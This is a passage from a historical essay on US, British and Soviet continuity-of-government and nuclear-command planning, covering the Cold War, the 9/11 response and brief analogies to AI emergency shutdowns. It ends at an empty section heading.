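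In Mann's account, three teams would leave Washington for separate locations when the country was under nuclear attack or believed an attack was imminent. Each team had 40 to 60 officials, a Cabinet member ready to become president, and an experienced leader to act as White House chief of staff. If the Soviet Union found and destroyed one team, another would take over. Dick Cheney, then a congressman, and Donald Rumsfeld, who ran a pharmaceutical company, regularly acted as chief of staff. Both had held the real post under President Ford.

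The chief of staff was important because the Cabinet member might know little about war. Agriculture Secretary John Block and Commerce Secretary Malcolm Baldrige both took part as Cabinet members who would become president. They also served as designated survivors, Baldrige in February 1985 and Block a year later. The secret programme offered them staff and practice that they would otherwise have lacked in that role.

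Garrett Graff's history *Raven Rock* (2017), excerpted by the Indian disarmament group CNDP, describes a larger system behind the three teams. Five support groups of former officials, including former CIA director Richard Helms and former Senate leader Howard Baker, would go to different bunkers and wait for a successor to appear. The number of groups matches Carter's target of five successors.

### Finding a successor and believing him

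Scattering the successors made them safer but harder to find. If several were alive in different states, somebody had to work out which of them was president. Carter's directive required FEMA to develop procedures for "locating, communicating with, identifying, and authenticating dispersed successors".

FEMA first had to know where everyone on the list had gone, and then needed a working line to each of them to learn who was still alive. The person who answered had to prove his identity, and military commanders had to accept the result before they would obey him. If any of these steps failed, the country might have a lawful president whom nobody obeyed, or two officials who each believed that everyone above them was dead.

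FEMA had rehearsed parts of this on 6–8 May 1980 in an exercise called Nine Lives, with stand-ins playing the successors. Its director, John Macy, called the exercise very successful, but his letter to Carter, attached to a memorandum by Brzezinski (1980) in *Emergency Procedures for Presidential Succession*, lists many problems. The Justice Department still had to clarify parts of the succession law. The dispersal sites needed better communications, and the successors needed more support at the sites. Officials lacked a good procedure for deciding when to disperse and whom to send. The helicopter arrangements also needed review, twenty years after members of the National Security Council had struggled to reach their helicopters.

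Until the new system was ready, Carter could use an interim plan called Operation Treetop to send out five successors with small support teams whenever he judged the situation precarious. Radar would not have given enough warning for this, so the planners were counting on a long crisis. Most of the intelligence community thought the Soviet Union would need at least eight days to prepare for a war in Europe, although National Security Council staff cautioned that leaders might misread the signs.

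Leaders also most need to evacuate when they are most needed at their desks, a point of Graff's that the Valley News highlights in its review of his book. The teams reduced this problem by using the Agriculture Secretary and people from outside the government, whom the president could spare.

A successor would next have to prove their identity to the Pentagon. By Carter's time, presidents carried a card with codes that identified them before the Pentagon would accept a nuclear order. Burr recounts how Carter left his card in clothes that went to the dry cleaner's. After Reagan was shot in 1981, his card turned up in a shoe at the hospital, while the officer carrying his briefcase of war plans was still at the hotel where the shooting happened. Clinton also lost his card. All three had full staffs in peacetime, and a Cabinet secretary in a school gymnasium might easily have more trouble proving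 their identity.

A successor could use codes to convince a general of his authority, but the public, America's allies and the Soviet leadership had no way of checking them. The exercises therefore covered how "President" Block or "President" Baldrige might show that he was in charge. According to Mann, one option was to order an American submarine to surface, as visible evidence that the armed forces obeyed him.

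Surfacing a submarine is an ingenious idea, but it would prove only that the man had control of the military, and a coup leader could do the same. Mann notes that the American government considers control of the military when deciding whether to deal with a foreign leader after a coup. A president following a secret procedure would have had particular trouble showing that he was not a coup leader.

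### Exercises, cost and failures

The teams practised at least once a year during the 1980s. Participants usually left Andrews Air Force Base, outside Washington, in the middle of the night for a bunker or a disused military base. Their wives had only a telephone number to call in an emergency. Convoys of lead-lined trucks carried the communications equipment, and decoy convoys sometimes set out to confuse Soviet satellites. Each team ran an imaginary wartime government for three or four days. The organisers then pretended that a bomb was about to destroy it, and the next team took over. In one exercise, officials flew around the country for three days without landing, which was about the limit planners had given for the flying command post.

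Some exercises involved the regular military command. The National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan and Nuclear War* describes a set of 1982 exercises, one of them again called Nine Lives, in which participants practised making nuclear decisions and tested the procedures for presidential successors. This partly made up for a weakness in the Eisenhower drills, in which officials mostly practised travelling.

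Other parts of the system had hardly changed since Eisenhower's presidency. At his assigned desk inside Mount Weather, Richard Clarke, then a State Department official, found a telephone book labelled with the name of Christian Herter, who had been Secretary of State more than twenty years before.

The Pentagon closed the programme in 1994. The programme had run for 11 years and cost $8 billion, according to a *New York Times* report reprinted in the Roanoke Times' *Doomsday Plan Dead* (1994). The Los Angeles Times' *‘Doomsday Project’ Reportedly Scrapped* took the same figure from the *New York Times*, so the only source for the total is anonymous officials who spoke to one newspaper. The total is, however, consistent with Mann, who puts the budget at hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

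The money was supposed to buy a chain of command that would survive six months of nuclear war. The planners spent much of it on communications equipment, and Mann writes that a 1991 CNN investigation reported claims that the equipment malfunctioned and that officials wasted money on contracts. He does not describe the faults, so it is hard to tell whether a few radios failed or the teams could not have communicated with their commanders at all.

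The evidence of an organisational failure is better. The project combined more than 20 secret programmes, each known to only a handful of people. Bruce Blair, a former Strategic Air Command officer who had studied nuclear war plans, told the *New York Times* that it was difficult to find out even the technical characteristics of some of the plans. "No one knew what anyone else was doing", he said. The planners could not coordinate the White House, the Pentagon, the CIA and the State Department even in peacetime, when communications were intact.

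Because of secrecy, the exercises also left out officials in charge of the area around the capital, whose help a real president would have needed. The organisers discussed inviting the governors of Virginia and Maryland and the mayor of Washington, but dropped the idea because none of them had the right security clearance.

Continuity planning itself did not end in 1994. It went on with terrorism as the main threat.

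### Draft orders and the Eisenhower Ten

A successor would also have needed legal papers ready to sign. Eisenhower's agencies began drafting such papers in 1956, and they are now known as Presidential Emergency Action Documents. Vice's *Emergency Action Documents Show How the White House Plans for Apocalypse* quotes an official definition of them as "pre-coordinated legal documents" for use when an emergency disrupts normal government or law-making.

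Burr lists some early presidential emergency action documents, which a president could sign to proclaim a national emergency, set up a censorship office, or suspend habeas corpus, the right to have a court review one's detention. A military aide carried them in the president's satchel with the nuclear papers, which then included Eisenhower's advance delegation of nuclear authority to certain commanders. Time's *The Doomsday Blueprints* describes the documents as "never out of the President's reach". By 1979 Vice President Walter Mondale also had copies. Clift (1979) named continuity of government as their first objective in *PEADs*, a memorandum to Mondale.

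Eisenhower also chose men to run the wartime economy. According to Graff, there were nine, mostly private citizens, who would take charge of the private sector, seize assets and create new agencies until peace returned. Other accounts list ten, and the group is usually called the Eisenhower Ten. The Kennedy administration found out about them by accident in 1961. If war had broken out in Kennedy's first weeks, he might not have known who these men were or why they were giving orders.

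### Did the secret plans bypass the law?

Mann thinks they did. ABC News' *Secret 'Armageddon Plan' in Motion on 9/11* (2004) quotes him calling the scheme "never authorized by the Constitution or any federal law".

Much of the programme was nevertheless compatible with the 1947 Act. The Agriculture Secretary is on the statutory list, so he would be the lawful president if everybody above him were dead. Giving him a bunker and a staff would not change that. Carter's directive also treated finding and identifying successors as a basis for deciding who had legally succeeded.

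The conflict arises when someone higher on the list is alive but unreachable. Suppose the Speaker is in a cellar in Boston without a telephone, while the Commerce Secretary has a working link to the bomber crews. Under the Act, the Speaker has the better claim. According to Mann, Reagan's planners were prepared to set aside the legal line of succession in some circumstances, in which case the Commerce Secretary would give the orders.

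One can defend this as a necessity, because a nuclear war might be over before anybody found the Speaker. The planners' decision about Congress is harder to defend. They considered whether to reconstitute it after an attack and, as one of them told Mann, concluded that "it would be easier to operate without them". This was partly because reconstituting Congress would take time, and partly because a new House might elect a Speaker with a stronger claim to the presidency than their own candidate. The speed of a missile attack can't justify this decision, since the programme was preparing for a six-month war and the government had a bunker for Congress at the Greenbrier. The evidence comes from an unnamed participant, and the conclusion of an exercise is not always the policy in a real war, but it suggests that some planners saw reconstituting Congress, the lawful remedy, as a nuisance.

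The main argument for secrecy was that it protected the successors. This is a persuasive reason to hide their locations, but a much weaker reason to hide the rule for choosing a president. Congress could have passed a public law, without revealing any locations, under which the first listed official to reach the armed forces would act as president until the armed forces found a more senior one. Such a law might have encouraged an enemy to attack communications, but the National Security Council's staff believed that Soviet planners already gave those targets a very high priority. Reagan's administration chose not to ask Congress for legislation. A secret procedure for installing a president could also help somebody trying to seize power, with or without AI.

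The draft orders are more mixed. Some assume that Congress still exists. Under the official definition, an emergency action document may be a message to Congress, and Kennedy's papers included the one calling Congress into special session. But Graff believes the wartime orders and draft legislation would effectively have suspended the Constitution and the Bill of Rights. He also writes that the attorney general kept an emergency briefcase with FBI plans to round up thousands of Americans whom officials considered a threat.

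Preparing orders before a crisis can be a safeguard, since lawyers have time to object to a bad one and a frightened president is less likely to improvise a worse one. This only works if someone outside the president's circle can read the drafts. A draft order gives a president no new legal power, but with the courts scattered and censorship in force, few people could challenge an order that went too far.

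Members of Congress were still trying to see the documents in 2020. That April, two House chairmen asked the attorney general for copies and a briefing, according to the Brennan Center (2022), a legal institute that campaigns for more oversight of the documents. Senator Ed Markey introduced a bill in May.

### State legislatures and AI

At the height of the Cold War, the federal government also drafted a model continuity clause for the states, and 35 state constitutions contain versions of it. The clauses give state legislatures emergency powers. Legislatures have rarely used these powers, so courts have not had to decide which events trigger them or how far they extend.

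There is now a legal argument for settling these questions because people may use AI to disrupt infrastructure, elections or the economy, and states would have to respond. Lawyers who study emergencies have mostly written about governors, who usually lead the response. During the COVID-19 pandemic, however, governors in many states lost some of the legal authority and public support they needed for sweeping emergency orders, while many legislatures gained power. Legislatures may therefore have to act in an AI emergency, and it would be better if scholars interpreted the clauses and states amended them beforehand.

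This argument works best for AI-enabled disruption, the mildest of the three grades of AI catastrophe, in which legislators are alive and able to meet. Even then, a court might have to decide whether a clause from the nuclear age covers a blackout caused by a faulty AI system rather than an enemy. A legislature would be too slow to direct the response to a loss of control that spread within hours, but it could decide beforehand who may order a data centre in the state to disconnect and how long the order can last without legislators' approval.

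## Britain and the Soviet Union: dispersal and authority given in advance

British planners faced a harder version of the American problem, because nowhere in Britain is far from a likely target. During the 1950s they began building a single underground headquarters for the central government. By 1968 they had replaced it with a plan for small groups of ministers and officials to hide in different parts of the country. They also decided in advance who could order nuclear retaliation if the prime minister was dead or out of reach. The United States and the Soviet Union made similar arrangements, and the Soviet one, called Perimeter, relied heavily on automatic equipment.

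### The Strath report

In early 1954 Britain still planned to govern from London during a war, as it had in 1940. Ministers and several thousand officials would work in bunkers around Whitehall, the government district. Planners thought that leaving the capital would damage public morale.

The hydrogen bomb made them reconsider, because it would kill everybody in those bunkers. In December 1954 the government asked a small committee under William Strath, a Cabinet Office official, to study the bomb's effects, especially radioactive fallout. The committee reported the following March, assuming an attack with ten 10-megaton bombs aimed mainly at large cities. *A Threat of the Utmost Gravity to our Survival as a Nation* (Hall, 2026) quotes its estimate of 12 million dead and 4 million seriously injured, together nearly a third of the population. Subterranea Britannica's *Struggle for Survival*,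 a history of British civil defence that draws on released government files, adds that fallout would confine another 13 million people to their homes for at least a week.

Fallout was a problem for government as well as for public health, because it would stop people and supplies from moving. An undamaged county could not send food to its neighbour, and a surviving minister could not drive to a meeting. In the worst areas, the committee expected that "the household would become the unit of survival".

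In *Fall-out from a hydrogen bomb* (1955), Norman Brook, the Cabinet Secretary, accepted that the central government might stop working for a time. He wanted regional headquarters that could operate alone until ministers restored central government. He also let departments keep assuming that worsening relations would give them six months' warning of a war, and that they would have about seven days' notice of the attack itself. He wrote that departments needed some assumption to plan, and that these were "as reasonable as any other".

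The Strath committee had suggested that the local military commander might have to take over wherever civil control collapsed, but the government preferred to keep civilians in charge. It divided the country into regions, each under a Regional Commissioner, who would normally be a minister. After an attack, he would have "full powers of the Crown and Government" in his region, subject only to whatever instructions reached him from the centre. This authority, granted in advance, covered food, labour, policing and the courts.

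A 1966 exercise called Grass Seed gives an idea of how a commissioner might use these powers. In its scenario, seven hydrogen bombs hit south-west England, and law and order broke down within a week. The imaginary commissioner ordered public floggings and executions for looting. He also insisted that survivors pay for their food, to keep the economy going, but gave this up as unworkable.

### One headquarters at Corsham

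Planners chose Spring Quarry, near Bath, for the central government's headquarters. It was a disused stone mine at Corsham that had been an aircraft-engine factory during the Second World War. Building began in 1956 and finished in August 1962. The headquarters was about 90 feet underground and had some 800 rooms. It was supposed to keep 4,000 people alive and working for 30 days without help from the surface. Its codename changed every few years; Burlington and Turnstile are the best known.

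The planners first imagined a headquarters for fighting a long war. After the Strath report they expected the fighting to last only days, so Corsham's main task became keeping the survivors alive. Some departments were slow to adjust. The Home Office planned to run prisons and children's homes from the quarry until new instructions limited everyone to work that nobody could do elsewhere. Departments with nothing urgent to do, such as the Treasury, would send only a token staff and go into what planners called "cold storage". Communications took up much of the space this saved. Of the 3,780 people on the 1962 staffing plan, 1,219 would operate telephones, teleprinters and other signals equipment.

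Secrecy made this difficult to prepare. Personnel officers chose the staff by name, but most of those chosen did not know. On the day, each would receive a slip of paper telling them to go home, pack one bag and come back, with the advice to "take a book or so with you". Trains would carry them from west London to Warminster, where the army would give them stew and drive them to the quarry. Nobody could train at the site, and the Cabinet Office turned down a proposal for a dummy headquarters to practise in. In 1962 one Ministry of Defence planner complained that he was making decisions about a place without knowing where it was.

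The cover story was that Corsham was mainly a storage depot and a Post Office communications centre. To keep it believable, engineers left most of the telephones in storage. In 1962 the military chiefs pointed out that the armed forces would need up to four weeks to get their communications there working.

### What made Corsham unworkable

By the early 1960s missiles had become accurate enough to destroy the bunker. Planners thought it could survive a three-megaton bomb that exploded at least a mile away. But if a missile had an even chance of landing within half a mile, they put the chance of losing the bunker at 99 per cent. Its communications were more vulnerable. The same bomb could disable the neighbouring military communications centre from three and a half miles away and the radio tower from ten, so the people inside might survive but be unable to govern.

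Corsham's real protection was secrecy from the Soviet Union. That secrecy was already doubtful by January 1961, when 562 people knew the secret, and radio transmissions would reveal the location once the government moved in. The government therefore had a strong reason not to use its headquarters until the last moment.

It also had a political reason to wait. In 1961 the Cabinet Secretary told departments that during a crisis the government's main job would be to prevent war, and that senior ministers and officials had to be in Whitehall to do it. In July Prime Minister Harold Macmillan ordered that central government should stay in London until an attack. Corsham would be the seat of government afterwards and a second place from which to authorise nuclear retaliation. A deputy and staff would go there early. The Prime Minister and a party of 24 would follow by helicopter if there was time,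 but a Soviet missile attack would give them only minutes.

The Berlin crisis of 1961 and the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 showed that a confrontation could develop much faster than Brook had assumed. During the Cuban crisis, the government did not activate any civil-defence measures in time. Planners then cut the assumed preparation period from seven days to two or three. Under the existing timetable, an order on the third day to prepare Corsham would have had 80 per cent of its communications working by the sixth. With only two or three days to prepare, war might start before anybody gave that order.

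The shorter period affected the regions too. Officials doubted that they could appoint the Regional Commissioners in time. The headquarters at Catterick, in the north of England, was an ordinary barracks, and several hundred men would need at least two days to sandbag it.

### From reserve headquarters to Python

Planners had always wanted a reserve in case Corsham failed. As the table shows, they cut the reserve's planned size from about 1,500 people to little more than 100, and no version came into use.

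| Reserve | Planned size | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Tunnels at Drakelow, near Kidderminster (1955) | About 1,500 | Planners postponed all work until Corsham was complete |
| The same site (1961) | 300 | No work done |
| The same site, codenamed Linstock (1962) | About 100 | Work suspended because of the cost |
| Tack, in four regional headquarters (1962) | Four groups of 28 | No money or space, and the Soviet Union knew the sites |

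The reserves also raised a problem of rank, because a Regional Commissioner might be a more senior politician than the ministers at Drakelow and might not take orders from them.

In 1963 somebody suggested replacing the single site with small groups scattered across the country. Whichever groups survived would link up to form a new government. The idea became a plan called Python, which had replaced the Corsham plan on paper by 1965 and came into force in May 1968. The sites included naval bases in Cornwall and Dorset, a castle in the Scottish Highlands, a university building in Wales and a ship off the west coast of Scotland. Planners picked them partly because they had their own water and power and were far from likely targets.

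Little is publicly known about the groups themselves. Thin Pinstriped Line's *Planning For the End* (2021), a post on an anonymous defence blog, puts each one at 100 to 250 people but gives no source. The figure fits reasonably well with later plans for Corsham, which survived as a meeting place. By 1978 planners expected at least two Python groups, with eight ministers between them, to reach the quarry there within 30 days of an attack. Including other staff, the total would be about 1,000 people. Of these, 200 would handle shipping, oil, food and other supplies, twice as many as would handle the rest of home affairs.

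According to Thin Pinstriped Line, the prime minister would choose four to six middle-ranking ministers at the start of a crisis and rank them as prime ministers "designate". Each would go to a different site with a group and keep radio silence. After the attack, the groups would use army radio networks to find out who was alive, and the highest-ranking survivor would become prime minister. This was simpler than the American system, which had a disputed list of successors and moving teams. But it still depended on the groups being able to contact each other, because a minister ranked third could not otherwise tell whether the first two were dead or had a broken radio.

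The same blog reports that nobody ever rehearsed Python, because a drill might have revealed that Corsham was now largely a decoy. The lack of practice showed even in the parts that officials did test. During a 1980 exercise called Square Leg, the officer designated to run Corsham, who had held the post since 1963, was surprised to learn that the army was supposed to send an infantry company there in a war. Some investigation showed that the company was an escort nobody needed.

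Despite these weaknesses, Python was probably an improvement. An enemy could destroy Corsham with one accurate missile, but would have to find every group to destroy Python. The groups were also small enough to leave quickly. However, a group of perhaps 200 strangers could do much less than a headquarters of 4,000. Thin Pinstriped Line doubts that the groups could have provided more than the most basic government, and the regional headquarters would have had to do most of the governing for months.

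### Who could order retaliation

Dispersal would eventually produce a new prime minister, but perhaps not for weeks. Britain's bombers might be destroyed on their airfields before then, so the government needed people who could order retaliation at once.

In 1961 Macmillan appointed two ministers, Rab Butler and Selwyn Lloyd, as nuclear deputies, writing "First gravedigger" and "Second gravedigger" next to their names. One would stay in London and act if the prime minister was away from Downing Street, while the other would go to Corsham. Either could authorise a launch, but only after talking to the American president. According to Subterranea Britannica, if nobody could consult the prime minister, the "competent military authority" could order retaliation alone, provided he was certain that a nuclear attack had taken place.

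The last rule is an example of predelegation with two conditions. The officer must be sure of the attack, to guard against a launch triggered by a false radar signal, and he must have failed to reach the prime minister, to keep him from acting while a civilian could still decide.

Britain moved its main nuclear force to submarines at the end of the 1960s. Its best-known arrangement for giving authority in advance is now the letters of last resort, which each new prime minister writes to the commanders of the four missile submarines. The letters stay in a safe on board. A commander opens the letter only after concluding that a nuclear attack has destroyed the government and that nobody with authority is left to give orders. The options usually reported are that the commander should retaliate, not retaliate, put the submarine under an ally's command, or use their own judgement. When the prime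 minister leaves office, officials destroy the letters unread.

Strictly speaking, only the last option is predelegation. In the others, the prime minister makes the decision in advance, without knowing who will attack or why, and may be dead by the time anyone reads it. A bomber commander in 1961 had only minutes, but a submarine at sea is hard to find, so its crew can spend days listening for broadcasts and trying to contact headquarters before opening the safe.

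### American predelegation and Perimeter

President Eisenhower gave American commanders this kind of authority in the late 1950s. He first let them use nuclear weapons to defend the country against incoming bombers. By the end of 1959, instructions also allowed certain senior commanders to retaliate for a nuclear attack if they had no time to consult the president or could not reach him.

This alarmed McGeorge Bundy, President Kennedy's national security adviser. In January 1961 he warned Kennedy that a commander who faced a large Soviet military action, and could not reach the president because communications had failed at either end, might start a nuclear war on his own initiative. Kennedy still left the instructions in force.

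The Soviet Union completed Perimeter in the mid-1980s, when its leaders feared that American missiles could hit Moscow within minutes of launch. In the usual account, the system stayed off until the high command switched it on during a crisis. Sensors then monitored for signs of nuclear explosions, such as light, shock waves and radiation, while other equipment checked whether the links to the high command still worked. If the sensors detected explosions and the links had failed, authority passed to a few duty officers in a deep bunker. They could fire command rockets, which would transmit launch orders to the surviving nuclear missiles as they flew across the country.

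On this account, Perimeter could not start a war by itself, though it is often called a doomsday machine. Leaders had to activate it, and the duty officers had to fire the rockets. It is less clear how much of a safeguard the officers were, because if their orders were to launch whenever the conditions were met, they could prevent a mistake only by disobeying.

Most of the evidence comes from interviews with retired Soviet officers and weapons designers. The most important source is Valery Yarynich, a former colonel who worked on the system and later described it to the American journalist David Hoffman and to Bruce Blair, the critic of the National Program Office's secrecy. Some interviewees said the system could launch without a human decision, but Yarynich said the leadership had considered and rejected this. His account is more detailed, but he was describing secret work from memory,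 and the operating rules have never been published.

### Stabilising or dangerous?

Yarynich thought Perimeter made war less likely. Suppose a Soviet leader had ten minutes to respond to a radar warning that might be false. Without Perimeter, he might launch immediately, for fear that he would soon be dead and his missiles useless. With it, he could switch the system on and wait, because retaliation would follow even if he was killed. If the warning proved false, he would have launched nothing. The British letters have the same advantage, since a prime minister does not need to hurry if a submarine can retaliate later.

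Yarynich's argument is better than the more familiar one, that an enemy won't try to kill the leaders if doing so achieves nothing. The familiar argument works only if the enemy knows about the arrangement, but the Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, and Eisenhower's instructions stayed classified for decades. Yarynich's argument works even if the enemy doesn't know about the arrangement, because it depends only on the leader's confidence in his own system.

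The argument against these arrangements is that each one removes a person who could have said no. Nuclear specialists call the underlying conflict the "always/never" problem, because weapons should always work when a lawful leader orders their use and never otherwise. Predelegation makes it more likely that weapons will work when they are needed, but also more likely that they will be used without such an order. Designers of an automatic shutdown for AI systems face a similar choice, although a mistaken shutdown would usually be easier to reverse than a mistaken launch.

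Adding conditions helps, but less than it seems to. Suppose that in a given crisis there is a one in 1,000 chance of the sensors falsely reporting an explosion, and the same chance of the links to the high command failing. If the faults are unrelated, both will happen in only one crisis in a million. But they may well have a common cause. An accidental nuclear explosion near a command centre could both set off the sensors and cut the links. Extra conditions also make the system more likely to fail to respond to a real attack.

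A system that correctly detects an attack may still respond badly. One missile fired by mistake could destroy a capital and meet every condition for retaliation, but retaliating in full would turn an accident into a general war. In 1960, American planners made much the same objection to letting commanders launch after losing a set number of bases.

The danger therefore depends a good deal on how long the person with the authority can safely wait. Bundy's commander was in the worst position, because his forces might be under attack and he could lose them by hesitating. A submarine commander can take days to make sure. Perimeter's duty officers were in between. They could wait as long as their bunker and the command rockets survived, but it is unclear from the interviews whether their orders allowed them to.

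## 11 September 2001 and later activations

The American government first put its continuity plan into effect on the morning of 11 September 2001. It had prepared for a missile attack, or for a long crisis that would give leaders time to evacuate. Instead, 19 hijackers seized four airliners. They flew two into the World Trade Center in New York and one into the Pentagon, and crashed the fourth in Pennsylvania when its passengers fought back. The attacks lasted 109 minutes from the first hijacking to the last crash.

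The president, the vice president and the Cabinet all survived, so nobody had to use the succession law. But leaders with full staffs still could not find out what was happening, or get an order to the people who needed it, before the attack was over.

### An attack lasting under two hours

*We Have Some Planes*, the first chapter of the 9/11 Commission's official report, is the main source for the morning and reconstructs events from tapes, logs, radar data and interviews. The table lists each attack alongside what the country's leaders were doing at the time.

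| Time | The attacks | The leaders |
|---|---|---|
| 8:14–8:46 | Hijackers take over American 11 and fly it into the North Tower | Nobody in the White House, or with President Bush in Florida, knows about the hijacking |
| 9:03 | United 175 hits the South Tower | At 9:05 Bush, in a school classroom, hears that America is under attack |
| 9:28 | Hijackers take over United 93 | Bush's staff are arranging his return to Washington |
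| 9:34–9:37 | American 77 circles near Washington and hits the Pentagon | Bush leaves the school at 9:35; Vice President Cheney enters the tunnel to the White House shelter at 9:37 |
| 9:54–9:59 | United 93 heads for Washington; its passengers revolt at 9:57 | Air Force One takes off at 9:54; at 9:59 the White House asks for continuity-of-government measures |
| 10:03 | United 93 crashes | Officials on a White House video conference hear that two or three more aircraft may be missing |
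| 10:10–10:20 | No hijacked aircraft left in the air | Cheney authorises fighters to shoot down an approaching aircraft, and Bush confirms the order |
| 10:31 | None | The order reaches the regional air-defence centre |

Cold War planners had measured warning time as the minutes between radar detecting a missile and the missile arriving. On 11 September 2001 the first warnings came from flight attendants and air traffic controllers, and most of these warnings never got beyond the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs American air traffic control. The FAA's Boston controllers knew about the first hijacking by 8:25 a.m., but its administrator learned from television that a plane had crashed.

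The same thing happened with United 93, the last plane. FAA headquarters knew by 9:34 that hijackers had taken it. At 9:49 the agency's command centre suggested that someone decide whether to request fighters, and an official at headquarters replied that "everybody just left the room". The air-defence centre that would have had to intercept the plane did not hear about it until 10:07, four minutes after it crashed.

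Agents could move Cheney quickly because his shelter was under the White House. At 9:33 a supervisor at Reagan National Airport told the Secret Service that an unidentified aircraft was heading towards the White House. The officer who took the call was about to raise the alarm when the supervisor said the plane was turning away. It then began to circle back. Agents pulled Cheney out of his chair just before 9:36, and he reached the tunnel about a minute later. He could not have got near Mount Weather or Raven Rock in that time.

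The shelter protected him, but he learned very little there. Graff, the historian of Raven Rock, describes a confused first hour in this Cold War bunker, as officials watched the news and tried to get reliable information from the FAA, the CIA and the Pentagon.

Bush wanted to go back to Washington. His chief of staff, the Secret Service and Cheney thought it was too dangerous, and Air Force One took off without a destination. In the air Bush was hard to attack but hard to talk to, the same trade-off that the National Security Council's staff had found in 1980 when they compared submarines with motels. Bush and Cheney had no open line and relied on separate calls. The connection to the shelter kept dropping, and for a time Bush could not reach Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld.

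This was partly because Rumsfeld had gone to the Pentagon car park to help with the rescue and joined the military command centre only shortly before 10:30. Cheney and Rumsfeld had both spent years rehearsing for nuclear war in Reagan's secret exercises, so inexperience at the top explains little of what went wrong. The people below them had never trained for hijackers who wanted to crash the plane.

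### Three conference calls

The FAA, the White House and the Pentagon each set up a conference call before 9:30 to coordinate the response. None of the three calls included the right people from both the FAA and the Defense Department before 10:00. One witness told the 9/11 Commission that the White House and Pentagon calls were "competing venues" for making decisions.

The Pentagon's call began at 9:29 with a request for an update from the FAA, but nobody had added the agency to the call. Operators then had equipment problems and trouble finding secure telephone numbers. An FAA representative joined at 10:17, but he had no responsibility for hijackings, no access to the agency's decision-makers and none of the information its senior officials had.

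Reagan's programme had bought convoys of lead-lined trucks to keep leaders in contact after a nuclear attack. In 2001 most of the telephone network was working, yet officials could not connect the FAA with the military for 48 minutes. Better hardware would have helped Bush on his plane, but the FAA and the military needed a list of current phone numbers and practice in using it.

### The shoot-down order

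An order to use force normally goes from the president to the secretary of defense, then to the military commander. On 11 September the order started with the vice president, who has no command authority of his own while the president is able to serve.

Between 10:10 and 10:15 a military aide told Cheney that a hijacked aircraft was 80 miles from Washington and asked for permission to engage it. Cheney agreed at once. The aircraft was United 93, which had already crashed, but the Secret Service was following a projection of its course and did not know this.

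Cheney told the Commission that he was acting on an earlier conversation with Bush, who also remembered giving the authorisation. Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, recalled hearing Cheney's side of such a call. Cheney's wife and his chief of staff were both taking notes nearby, but neither recorded the call, and no other document does, though the Commission says the records for that morning are incomplete. Joshua Bolten, the deputy chief of staff, had not heard about an earlier conversation, so he suggested that Cheney ring the president to check. Bush confirmed the order in a two-minute call that began at 10:18.

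Whoever is right, for several minutes nobody in the shelter could be certain that the order was lawful, even though the president was alive and had a telephone.

The shoot-down order reached the regional air-defence centre at 10:31 through an instant-messaging system, but the officers there disagreed about what it meant. Their commander did not pass it on because he was unsure of its consequences. The fighter pilots over Washington, who had come from Langley in Virginia, had instructions only to identify aircraft by type and tail number. Nobody had told them about the hijackings, and the lead pilot thought he might be looking for a Russian cruise missile. At 10:39 Cheney nevertheless told Rumsfeld that the pilots had the order, and said he understood they had already shot down "a couple of aircraft".

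By contrast, the general in charge of an Air National Guard wing at Andrews Air Force Base told a second group of fighter pilots, who took off starting at 10:42, that they could decide for themselves whether to shoot. A Secret Service agent had relayed to him by telephone what the agent understood to be Cheney's wishes. Bush and Cheney did not know these planes were in the air, and the Commission found no evidence that the military's national command centre knew either.

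Military officials later maintained that they would have stopped United 93 if the passengers had not. The Commission wrote, "We are not so sure." The plane would probably have reached Washington between 10:13 and 10:23, at least eight minutes before the air-defence centre received permission to shoot.

Giving pilots such authority in advance would have risked mistaken shootdowns, because many of the morning's reports were false. Officials believed for a while that American 11 was still flying towards Washington, long after it had hit the North Tower, and that hijackers had also taken a Delta flight that was in no trouble. At about 10:30 the shelter heard of another hijacked plane, five to ten miles away, and Cheney said to "take out" the aircraft, which turned out to be a medical helicopter. The delay that might have let United 93 through also made it less likely that American pilots would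 shoot down its crew. Britain's 1961 rule for retaliating without orders required certainty about the attack, which few officials had that morning.

The most effective official decision of the morning involved no national leader. After learning that a plane had struck the Pentagon, Ben Sliney, the national operations manager at the FAA's command centre, ordered every aircraft in the country to land at the nearest airport. Nobody had given such an order before. About 4,500 aircraft landed without an accident.

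Sliney could see the national picture and had direct contact with the controllers who would carry out the instruction. He also had a much easier decision than Cheney, because a plane that lands unnecessarily can take off again. In an AI emergency that developed this fast, the equivalent might be an engineer who can disconnect a data centre without waiting for a minister. Granting that power in advance would be reasonable if reconnecting is easy, but much more dangerous if hospitals depend on the data centre.

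### The officials who stayed away

The White House asked for continuity-of-government measures at 9:59, four minutes before the last crash and 56 minutes after the second tower was hit. Larry Sabato, a political scientist at the University of Virginia, later wrote that the plan "failed outright" that day. This is a little unfair, since the plan had barely started when the attack ended, but the late start was an obvious weakness.

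By the evening the government was working normally from Washington. Bush addressed the country and then met his National Security Council. According to the 9/11 Commission, Secretary of State Colin Powell returned from Peru in time to join them. Bolten soon ran a group on domestic problems, such as helping the victims and limiting the damage to the economy.

The continuity plan mattered more as protection against whatever came next. On 1 March 2002, *The Washington Post* reported that Bush had sent about 100 senior civilian managers to live and work secretly outside the capital; Democracy Now!'s *The U.S. Forms a Shadow Government of a Hundred* excerpts the article. Other accounts put the number between 75 and 150 and said the managers came from every department and rotated through two fortified sites on the East Coast. Relatives and colleagues could reach them only through a toll-free number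 and an extension.

This solved the problem that had defeated the planners of 1960, because the officials would already be away when a surprise attack came. It also cost far less than keeping a Cabinet in a bunker. The name "shadow government" was misleading, because these managers could keep departments running, but none of them would have become president if Bush and everyone else in the line of succession had died.

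The secrecy was incomplete. The Federation of American Scientists (2002), which campaigns against excessive government secrecy, noted that an American magazine and a Cleveland newspaper had reported the activation the previous October, but hardly anyone had noticed. *Gov't Seeks Safety in Secret Locations* (Woodward, 2002), an Associated Press report, found that many people living near the hidden sites were sure they knew the locations.

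Congressional leaders were less well informed. Robert Byrd, the Senate's president pro tempore and therefore third in line to the presidency, said nobody had told him about the arrangement, as did Tom Daschle, the majority leader. The White House responded with records showing that two Senate officers had received a briefing on 22 September and toured one of the sites. According to an article excerpted by Democracy Now!, administration officials added that Byrd had declined a similar briefing two days later. The two officers said their briefing had not covered the executive branch's plans.

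These accounts are compatible if the September briefing was about where Congress would go. The White House would then have been technically right that it had briefed the Senate, and Byrd would have been right that he did not know. His not knowing mattered because, if the three people ahead of him on the list had died, he would have been in charge of about 100 officials in hiding without knowing that they existed.

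### 6 January 2021

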